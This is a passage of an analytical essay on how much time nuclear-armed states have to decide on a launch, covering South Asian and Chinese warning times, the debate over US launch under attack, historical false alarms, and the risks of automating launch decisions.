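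Radar cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one inside the same type of missile, so even thirty more minutes of tracking would not have shown which kind was coming. Pakistani officers waited and learned from the explosion that the warhead was conventional, and Pakistan fought on with conventional weapons. *Stability Under Pressure* (2026), from the French think tank Ifri, warns against reading the crisis as a collapse of deterrence, though it describes India as testing how much it can do on the assumption that Pakistan will absorb the attack.

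*Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani research institute CISS, is more pessimistic. It describes BrahMos as able to carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and argues that in a severe crisis Pakistan would have to plan for the worst. Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025), also writing in Pakistan, fear that hypersonic missiles will add to the pressure to strike first. There is some evidence against these views. In March 2022 a BrahMos flew into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not fire back. India called the launch an accident. But that was in peacetime, and in May 2025 a BrahMos hit a base next to the Pakistani army's headquarters during a war. Officers who found out only afterwards that a missile was conventional may be less willing to wait next time.

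### China's new warning system

China is building a warning system that would let its leaders launch missiles before an incoming strike lands, which they could not do before. The US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), judges that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards what it calls early warning counterstrike, in effect launch under attack, and expects it to keep training for this through the decade, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. According to Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Large radars can then probably pick up the warheads from thousands of kilometres away.

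Those times are close to the American ones, and China is fielding the missiles to go with them. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports the Pentagon's estimate that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, very likely to support this kind of launch. War on the Rocks counts 320 silos in three new fields and at least three early-warning satellites, and notes Russian assistance. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) independently estimates about 600. This is evidence of equipment and training, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders have decided to launch before impact, and the Pentagon's wording is cautious.

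China's case also complicates the idea that technology takes time away from leaders. American missiles have not become faster. Without warning satellites, a leader can respond only after an attack. Satellites give earlier warning, but a leader who also has loaded silos has perhaps ten minutes to launch those missiles before they could be destroyed.

### Where the premise holds

Decision time for the United States is short, but new missiles have done little to shorten it. The worst case depends on the fastest attack, and a glider that takes 24 minutes is slower than a submarine missile that takes 15. This worst case has been roughly the same since the Cold War. Only a weapon that evades recognition, such as a disguised orbital warhead or an undetected cruise missile, would leave the president much less time. The same reasoning applies to Russia, although a new generation of missiles in Europe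 could shorten its worst-case decision time, as Moscow feared in 1983.

China is moving into the American and Russian position largely by its own choice. The premise that missiles leave very little time to decide holds with little qualification in South Asia, where the whole flight may last less than five minutes and the part after detection less than one. This was true before any hypersonic glider entered service, because India and Pakistan share a border that short-range ballistic missiles have been able to cross in minutes for decades.

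## Forces that can wait: survivable weapons and riding out an attack

A leader has to decide within minutes only if the order must go out before the missiles land. The argument for automation assumes this deadline as well as short warning, but the deadline may not exist even when warning is very short. Pakistan's leaders might have less than a minute after detecting a cruise missile, but if they, their weapons and their communications survived the strike, they could take until the next day to choose a response.

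How long a state can wait depends on what still works after an attack:

*latest time to decide = the moment when the state loses its last usable weapons, its last person entitled to give the order, or its last link to the crews, whichever comes first*

The missiles in American silos must be launched within about 23 minutes of an enemy firing intercontinental missiles at them, or risk being destroyed. Submarine missiles can wait for weeks. American missile submarines stay on patrol for 77 days on average, and in 2014 one stayed out for 140. How long a decision to use their weapons can wait therefore depends on whether the leaders and their communications links to the submarines survive.

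Waiting also gives a leader better evidence. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) separate two questions about any warning, whether the attack is real and whether the president responds immediately. The answers combine into four outcomes:

| | President launches at once | President waits |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Retaliation with all forces, including silo missiles | Retaliation with the forces that survive |
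| The warning is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call |

Launching at once helps only if the attack is real, and how much it helps depends on how much the silo missiles would add to the retaliation. Published force numbers allow a rough estimate.

### What the United States would have left

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the United States has about 1,670 warheads on its long-range forces: 400 on silo missiles, 300 at bomber bases and roughly 970 on submarines. The Navy has 14 missile submarines. Eight to ten are usually at sea, each with about 90 warheads on 20 missiles. Four or five of those are on "hard alert", in position and ready to fire, and the others at sea could reach that state within hours or days.

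Suppose that a surprise attack destroys every silo, every bomber on its base and every submarine in port.

| | Deployed warheads | Left after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 400 | 0 |
| Bombers | 300 | 0 |
| Submarines | about 970 | 720 to 900 |
| Total | about 1,670 | 720 to 900 |

About half the force survives, and even if only the boats on hard alert could fire, the president would still have 360 to 450 warheads. The estimate of what survives does not depend much on one set of figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts around 1,000 warheads on 12 operational boats, or about 83 each, which leaves 670 to 830 at sea. Most of the warheads have a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and some yield 455 kilotons.

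In the 1970s, strategists had reason to think that submarines were not enough, because submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy hardened targets such as silos. A president who had lost the land-based missiles could have struck back only at cities, and would have expected the Soviet Union to destroy American cities in return. Some strategists feared that the president would give in instead. The present Trident missile can destroy hardened targets, so this objection is now much weaker.

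The U.S. Navy plans to start retiring its oldest ballistic missile submarines in 2027 and to replace the fleet with 12 larger ones, each with 16 missile tubes. The first new submarine is 17 months late, and the fleet could fall below 12 for about three years. However, the Navy may now load more warheads on each missile because the New START treaty, which capped American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026.

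### A small arsenal in known places

Now suppose a state has 20 missiles, all in silos whose positions its enemy knows. The enemy needs only 40 warheads to aim two at each silo. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, a silo survives with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. On average fewer than one missile survives, and the chance that none does is 0.96 to the power of 20, about 44 per cent.

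Less accurate warheads would leave more silos intact. If a quarter of the silos survived, the state would have five missiles, and missile defences might stop some of those. For its leader the premise is close to true, because waiting could mean losing the ability to respond. Such a state often cannot launch early either, since it may have no warning satellites. China spent decades in roughly this position, with a small force of silo missiles, and relied on its enemies doubting that they could destroy them all.

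Fixed positions make a nuclear force vulnerable more than small size does. Britain's arsenal is small, but it has no land-based missiles and keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. China has added submarines and truck-mounted missiles. Its 320 new silos could also help it ride out an attack, even though the Pentagon thinks China is loading them to launch on warning. An enemy that could not tell which silos held missiles would have to target all of them, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. The United States has only 400 warheads on its silo missiles.

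### How launching early became the cheap answer

The American dispute over launch under attack began with an argument about where to base the MX missile. In the 1970s, Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten silos while the United States was developing the MX, a large new missile. The Pentagon planned to shuttle 200 of them among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads so that Soviet planners could not know which shelters to hit, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, the Pentagon then put 50 MX missiles into existing silos and adopted launch under attack for all its silo missiles as an "interim" measure, which is still in effect. The association names low cost as the policy's main advantage.

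Congress knew of the alternatives. A Congressional Research Service paper (1981) prepared for the debate set out nine proposals, including defending the missiles with interceptors, launching them on warning, putting them on aircraft or small submarines, and relying only on bombers and submarines. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, identified five ways of basing the missile that seemed feasible and gave reasonable prospects of survival, but every one had serious risks, high costs or other drawbacks. None was likely to protect the MX until close to the end of the 1980s.

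The Office of Technology Assessment also compared the communications that each option needed, and found that they were the main cost only for launch under attack. That option relies on warning and orders that must work within minutes, instead of on protecting the missiles. Soviet accuracy made American silos vulnerable, but the United States could have moved its missiles or accepted the loss of some of them. The short deadline for launching silo missiles is therefore partly the result of a choice about money and land.

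### The case for keeping launch under attack

In 2023, Adam Lowther, who had called for an American dead hand in 2019, and Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, defended launching on attack in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They argue that the option is meant mainly to deter an attack, and only secondarily to save missiles, because a Russian planner who cannot know whether the warheads will land on empty silos will find an attack less attractive. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised several presidents, had also seen launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive. Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Reagan, criticised the idea in the Washington Post.

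Lowther and Williams also argue that if American missiles could not launch quickly, Russia could fire one wave, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and fire again at those. This "shoot-look-shoot" method needs fewer warheads than trying to destroy every silo at once. With American missiles on alert, Russia must commit far more of its force to the first strike. They estimate that destroying the silo force would take more than all of Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles.

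The tactical argument is sound, but it supports keeping missiles that *can* launch quickly, not planning to launch them before impact. A president could keep the missiles on alert, wait for the first detonations, and fire those that survived before a second wave arrived. Russia could not be certain that the president would wait, so some of the doubt would remain. Lowther and Williams reply that only taking the missiles off alert would show a real commitment to giving up the option of launching before impact. They may be right, but the United States would benefit from a lower risk of launching by mistake whether or not Russia believed the plan had changed.

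Another reason for launching early is damage limitation, or destroying enemy weapons before they can be used. Garwin supported prompt launch as a deterrent, but in *Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), recorded for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he explained why it would fail to limit damage in retaliation. A country that has struck first will expect a reply and have its remaining missiles ready to launch. If American missiles left their silos 25 minutes after a Russian launch, they would take another 30 minutes to arrive. Russia would have had 55 minutes to fire whatever it had held back, and its radars and satellites would have detected the incoming missiles.

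### The case against it

In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe estimating how many silo missiles would survive if the president waited. They simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 loaded silos, 10,000 times each, using published data on accuracy and blast. They deliberately favoured the attacker by assuming that every Russian missile worked and that there was no fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another arriving behind it. Leitenberg (2026) lists both unreliable missiles and fratricide among the constraints on any such attack.

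In a simulated Russian attack with one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 American silo missiles survived. When Russia used all its deployed ballistic missiles, with three or four warheads for each silo, about 102 survived. Launching early would save 195 to 298 warheads. The submarines at sea and the surviving silo missiles would together have about 820 to 1,100 warheads, so launching early would add roughly a fifth to a third to the retaliation.

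Even this may exaggerate the gain from launching on warning. Montoya and Kemp count 138 military targets that the United States would strike to destroy Russian nuclear forces, and estimate that covering them takes 300 warheads. If the United States launched all 400 silo missiles on warning, it would have 100 warheads left for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, the missiles that the 300 warheads were meant to destroy would already have been launched, so the 102 surviving American warheads could cover the targets planned for the other 100. This depends on Russia firing everything. In the smallest attack, Russia would keep many missiles in reserve, and the 205 surviving American warheads could not cover all the sites. But by Garwin's reasoning, Russia would fire those missiles before the American warheads arrived.

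Montoya and Kemp's main objection to the option of launching early is that it makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. They argue that the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack with or without that option. This is slightly too strong, because a president might be killed before ordering retaliation, a risk that an early launch would avoid. The argument holds if someone else can give the order afterwards. Three former heads of Strategic Command, George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have called for the United States to abandon launch under attack.

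Lowther and Williams answer that layers of safeguards caught every past error, and that having an option is different from having a policy of using it. The Biden administration made the same distinction in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, writing that the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". Bruce Blair did not think official policy settled the matter. According to the National Security Archive, he held that both the United States and Russia had come to rely on hair-trigger readiness for their land-based missiles. He was worried about habit. Officers who have trained for a ten-minute conference will probably hold one in a real alert, and a president who joins the call will hear how long remains before the silos are hit. If the official statement is right, planners could remove that deadline from the briefing and lose very little.

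### What can fail while a state waits

The case for waiting assumes that an order can still reach the crews. If an attack destroys the underground control centres, aircraft can send launch commands to the silo missiles. Submarines get their orders by radio, partly through relay aircraft. An enemy could attack the aircraft, ground stations and satellites, or try to break into the networks that join them. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1981 that money and effort could produce acceptable communications for each way of basing the MX missile, but that a system able to survive every contingency would be extremely difficult to build. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) described a shift in American doctrine away from relying only on prompt and large-scale retaliation. That shift requires the network to work during and after an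 attack as well as for the first half hour.

The leaders may not survive either. The Institute for Defense Analyses calls an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat for decision time. American law lists who succeeds a dead president, starting with the vice-president and the speaker of the House of Representatives. But officers would have to find out which successors were alive, confirm the identity of the next in line and connect that person to commanders, perhaps while Washington was burning. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive too soon for many of the successors to reach safety.

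A force that can ride out an attack frees the president from having to decide before impact, but it can also create pressure to predelegate the authority to retaliate, because the president may not survive. American presidents predelegated this authority during the Cold War. Each additional person who holds it makes retaliation more certain, but could also misuse it or misread the situation.

Predelegation of this kind still leaves more to human judgment than an automatic launch would. A general in an airborne command post who knows that cities have been destroyed and cannot reach any successor to the president can weigh that evidence and refuse to fire. Much depends on how the president words the permission. A false radar track cannot trigger a permission that applies only after confirmed nuclear explosions, but a broken communications network might trigger one that requires only loss of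 contact.

Submarines may also become easier to find. Lowther and Williams point to underwater drones, passive sonar and faster analysis of satellite data, and recall that a Soviet submarine collided with the USS James Madison as it left its Scottish base in 1974. Eight to ten of the 14 boats are at sea at any time, which is more than half the fleet, though Lowther and Williams call it a small portion. An enemy would have to find nearly all of them at about the same time. If it had a 50 per cent chance of sinking each of eight boats, independently of the others, it would sink all eight less than once in 250 attempts, and on average four boats with 360 warheads would remain. If the chance were 90 per cent for each boat, it would sink all eight in 43 per cent of attempts.

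The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. A new kind of sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the rest. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a sensor, but anyone who had one would have good reason to hide it. Montoya and Kemp suggest that the United States could restore launch under attack if submarines became vulnerable, which assumes that it would learn of the vulnerability in time.

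Weapons on land face a more immediate threat. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), 32 specialists describe how new technology could affect nuclear forces. They think it undermines several assumptions, including that these forces are relatively safe from non-nuclear attack. Sensors and phones now record where people and equipment go, and AI can search those records for patterns, which could help an enemy track mobile launchers and their crews. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. The American estimate above already counts every bomber on base as lost, so a similar attack would not change it. A state that depends on a few dozen truck-mounted launchers would have more reason to worry, and might respond by preparing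 to launch its missiles at shorter notice.

Some states can afford survivable weapons more easily than others. The second of the new American submarines will cost about $9 billion, more than most nuclear-armed states could easily spend on one boat. But the United States is already paying nearly $130 billion for the class, so it could rely on these submarines for retaliation without buying new hardware. It also plans to spend $141 billion on Sentinel, a new silo-based missile that, as Kristensen and colleagues note, will not make silos less vulnerable. Making the land-based force survivable would cost even more. Lowther and Williams want mobile missiles, more deeply buried facilities and bombers dispersed on nuclear alert. They agree with their opponents that a force able to absorb an attack is better than one that depends on immediate launch, but they doubt that current plans will produce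 one.

### Lengthening the time to decide

The simplest measure is for a president to change the guidance Strategic Command uses to write its war plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) proposed removing every option to launch on warning and taking silo missiles off alert. Submarines could stay ready to fire, because they do not need to launch before an attack lands. Under such guidance, officers would not ask the president for a decision before the first nuclear explosion. The president, who has sole authority to order a launch, could still demand an early one, but the staff would not have prepared it.

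Lower alert rates go further, because they make a quick launch physically impossible. Crews might have to reinstall a part, for example, before a missile could fire. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert at the start of 2026, nearly all of them American or Russian. The usual objection is that both sides would rush to restore their missiles to alert in a crisis, and that the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists responds by proposing that the United States keep its missiles off high alert even in a crisis. That would work only if leaders kept to the policy when frightened, which would be easier with many submarines at sea. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, sets out the deterrence case against taking missiles off alert but treats longer decision time as a goal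 in its own right, which leaves room for other ways to gain time.

The Institute for Defense Analyses looked for ways to gain time both before and after an attack. If intelligence picked up signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, planners could start developing options early, although an enemy that noticed might think the United States was about to strike first. New sensors, or better use of existing ones, could give earlier and clearer warning, and Shaw and colleagues also list greater confidence in warning among the benefits of new technology. Better assessment after an attack would help a president respond to what had actually happened. It does not carry the risk that early preparation does, and a ride-out posture makes more use of it.

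A state can also give its rival more time to decide by posing less of a threat to the rival's weapons. American planning has long called for enough weapons to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch, a goal known as damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to fire early in a crisis, before American missiles can reach theirs. In August 2026 NBC News reported that a Pentagon review would put less weight on damage limitation. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, were leading the review. Advocates of a larger arsenal objected that the United States needs superiority to make its threats believable.

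If the change goes through, leaders in Moscow and Beijing will have somewhat less reason to fear losing their missiles, though they would probably want to see changes in American forces as well as in American statements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the same review would give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. The Navy is already developing a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Officers in the country under attack would be unsure whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, as Pakistan's officers were about the BrahMos at Nur Khan.

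## What the minutes are for: false alarms and checking

Only a state that cannot ride out an attack, or believes it cannot, needs a machine that decides quickly, and it needs that machine to decide well. The best public evidence on whether a machine would decide well comes from false alarms, because the records show how officers used the few minutes they had and which observations convinced them that no attack was under way.

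Such alarms were routine in the Cold War. When American sensors detected something unusual, officers at the main command posts held a conference to evaluate it. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a run of computer errors in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They counted 3,703 routine conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, four times in that period. By then, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

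### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979 the warning display at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

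Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that a White House aide forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The officers concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

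The next year's errors came from a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip began to replace some zeros with 2s at random. On 3 June 1980 Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020 intercontinental ones. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), twelve minutes after the first error the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen showed none of these missiles, because its data arrived by another route.

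Within two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the officers took 32 minutes to close the matter, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

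On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile field lined up so that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite centre, had about ten minutes to judge the alarm, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He checked for visual confirmation of a launch, reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and reported the alarm as false.

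Petrov also mentioned that the ground radars showed nothing, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes or so of a real attack either.

In the last case, on 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the rocket's altitude and range resembled those of a Trident submarine missile, and that Norway had announced the launch a month earlier but the notice never reached the warning officers. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports that officials quickly saw the mistake and stood down,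 but doesn't give the time in minutes. The rocket was not flying towards Russia, so a few more minutes of tracking would have shown that it was not an attack.

### Two simple rules

Would a program with a fixed rule have caught these errors? Engineers could easily write two plausible rules: launch only if two different kinds of sensor detect the attack, and launch only if the attack includes at least 50 missiles.

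| False alarm | Time used | Two kinds of sensor | At least 50 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, 1979 | Under 6 minutes, or 8 | Blocks a launch if the program reads the sensors directly | Allows a launch (over 200 missiles) |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | 32 minutes | Blocks a launch if the program reads the sensors directly | Allows a launch (up to 2,020 missiles) |
| Sunlit clouds, 1983 | Up to 10 minutes | Blocks a launch | Blocks a launch (5 missiles) |
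| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No reliable figure | Might allow a launch, since the rocket was real | Blocks a launch (1 rocket) |

Together the two rules would have blocked a launch every time. This counts in favour of automation, but anyone who writes rules after seeing the cases can make them fit. The rule about numbers would also ignore some real attacks. In the orbital attack that Wright and Fetter describe, five warheads might be enough, and Petrov's reasoning would fail there too. The sensor rule is vulnerable to faulty data. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in the computers that collected and distributed the data, so a program that relied on those computers would have received the same false data.

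An automatic rule can fail on an error nobody planned for, as NORAD found in June 1980. After the false alarm on 3 June, its programmers installed an automatic interrupt to stop false data from going out. On 6 June, engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when the error recurred. The interrupt did not stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper, records that NORAD took three and a half minutes from the first false display to declare that there was no attack.

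The changes that followed relied less on filters and more on comparison. Strategic Air Command would alert its crews only after NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or the sensors showed an attack directly. NORAD also removed missile numbers from the test message.

Fixing known faults does not prevent every false alarm. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine training exercise set off a threat assessment conference because one missile's early track seemed to point at the United States. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, said that such false indications could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985 the GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events had continued.

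### How much one alarm proves

Suppose that the chance of an attack being under way is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor is 99 per cent accurate both ways. It detects 99 out of 100 real attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 out of 100 occasions when there is no attack. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real. The reasoning is easiest to follow with a million such occasions:

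- An attack is under way on 100 of them, and the sensor detects 99.
- There is no attack on the other 999,900, and the sensor gives a false alarm on 9,999.
- So 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is about 1 per cent.

If a second, independent sensor also gives an alarm, that leaves about 98 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so the chance of a real attack rises to about 50 per cent. A third alarm leaves 97 real attacks and 1 false alarm, which raises the chance to about 99 per cent. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by 99.

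This calculation depends heavily on the sensors being independent. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects every sensor display at once, such as test data in a shared computer, about 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms will appear on every display, no matter how many displays there are.

| Alarms received | Chance of a real attack, independent sensors | Chance of a real attack, one false alarm in ten shared |
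|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 9% |

More displays do not help, because the chance never gets above about 9 per cent. The five launches reported in 1983 are an extreme example. They came from one satellite viewing one area of cloud, so they were little stronger evidence than a single alarm. A program that treated them as five independent detections would have put the odds at nearly a million to one in favour of an attack. An enemy could also create a shared fault deliberately by feeding false data into several sensors.

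Designers therefore want sensors that work on different physical principles, and Hart and Goldwater call the American pairing of satellites with radars a fundamental feature of the warning system. But the missile's flight determines when each check is possible. In Blair's timeline, radars confirm an intercontinental attack about nine minutes after the satellites detect it, and the surest confirmation, a nuclear explosion, comes only when the missiles land. A computer can combine the evidence instantly, but radars cannot detect a warhead until it rises above their horizon. A state that automates its launch and acts on the satellites alone gains those nine minutes but loses the radar check.

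Extra checks also cause some real attacks to go unanswered. If a launch requires alarms from three sensors that each detect 99 per cent of attacks, about 3 per cent of real attacks will not trigger a launch. This is a serious loss only for a state that has to launch before impact.

Whoever programs an automatic system has to choose the starting figure, since no sensor supplies it. The figure of 1 in 10,000 may not suit a severe crisis, when leaders might reasonably put the chance of attack at 1 in 100. A single alarm would then raise it to 50 per cent, and two would raise it to 99 per cent. A system programmed with the peacetime figure would require more evidence than a crisis warrants, but using the crisis figure could let two coincidental errors start a war. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argued that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980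 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Petrov's alarm did come at a time of high tension.

Agahi (2026) also argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a threat. Current AI models can read diplomatic reports and news for context, but there is no tested way to turn that context into a probability of nuclear attack. People cannot do this reliably either, though a person who distrusts the estimate can ask for another check.

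### What automation can add

Computers already do much of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that the United States uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data and is probably exploring machine learning. The paper summarises the views of thirty nuclear and AI specialists at a February 2025 workshop. Agahi describes more recent projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that links satellite, radar and intelligence data. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect readings that suggest a broken sensor.

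Tools of this kind could have helped with all four false alarms. In 1979 and 1980 a program with direct access to the sensors could have flagged the contradiction in a second. In 1995 a program could have matched the rocket to a list of announced launches, if someone had entered the Norwegian notice. In 1983 better software might have recognised sunlit clouds, although the Soviet remedy also involved hardware. Forden and colleagues report that in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite over the Atlantic, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections.

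Faster fusion could save only perhaps two or three of the roughly four minutes that detection and assessment take in Blair's timeline. A clearer assessment might also shorten the conference that follows. Some workshop participants feared instead that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, which would use up the time saved. They also knew of no American guidance or metrics for comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, such as a change of doctrine.

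Automation is easier to justify for steps that people can reverse. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the bombers' engines because bombers have only a few minutes to escape and crews can switch the engines off. Even a reversible step carries a risk, because the other side may notice it. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, a US defence official would not promise that they wouldn't.

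Fusion can also hide errors. On 3 June 1980 officers found the fault by comparing the sensors' data with NORAD's message, and one command post's display with another's. If one program merges every source into a single estimate and sends it to every post, nobody can make either comparison. Automation bias would make the estimate harder to question. The American errors of 1979 and 1980 both arose in equipment that only processed and passed on data, yet the workshop's participants counted early warning, where rule-based software merely combines streams of data, among the low-stakes uses of AI.

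Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of determining whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding. The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed would combine the two, so a fault in detecting an attack would carry directly into the launch order.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

A program that detects missiles can learn from thousands of tests, space launches and natural events. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on the natural phenomena that can fool a satellite. No comparable data exist for the decision to launch, because every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. A program that dismissed every alarm would have been right each time, but it would also dismiss a real attack.

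Operating experience could not show that such a system is safe enough either. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* years, one can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly error rate is below 3/*n*. If the system may launch by mistake no more than once in two thousand years, as assumed earlier, it would have to run for about 6,000 years without a mistake to confirm that it meets this limit.

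Engineers can train programs on simulated attacks instead, as Horowitz noted in 2019, but the data that caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979 were themselves a simulated attack. Brown conceded in his memo that the staff could not immediately see that the attack was false, and the Union of Concerned Scientists titled its account *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. A program trained on such simulations would probably have classed this one as a real attack. The staff could tell it was false only because the live sensors had detected no missiles.

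### Luck and human error

Supporters of automation can answer that the people involved were lucky. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes Petrov as saying, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." He was also unusually well placed to doubt the computer. According to Russia Matters, he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the satellite system's programs, and the system had entered service before it was fully ready. Another officer might have confirmed the alarm. General George Butler, who later led Strategic Air Command, attributed the escape from nuclear war to skill, luck and divine intervention, "and I suspect the latter in greatest proportion".

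The four cases are also weak statistical evidence. Someone who wrongly confirmed half of all such alarms would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of judging four correctly in a row. People contributed to the alarms too. Somebody failed to pass on the Norwegian notice. On 3 June 1980, an airborne command post in the Pacific followed the procedure for a threat assessment conference and took off, although NORAD had already judged the data false.

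After the 1980 errors, the Department of Defense nevertheless said it was completely confident that its human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever the cause. Sagan was rightly sceptical of this kind of claim, and argued that officials blamed chips and individuals for faults in the system's design.

But the luck argument holds only if one person's judgment stood between the alarm and a launch, and in 1983 this was probably untrue. The satellite alarm had gone automatically to the Soviet General Staff, whose officers would have assessed it too. If they had believed it, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions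 on Soviet territory, before the leaders could order a launch. Even then, the leaders could have chosen not to respond.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the Russian forces of 1995 as still following launch-on-warning procedures. Podvig's account of the Soviet system makes that doubtful, though since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data of a missile attack. If Podvig is right, Soviet safety depended less on Petrov's intuition than on a rule that made everyone wait for evidence that sunlight could not produce.

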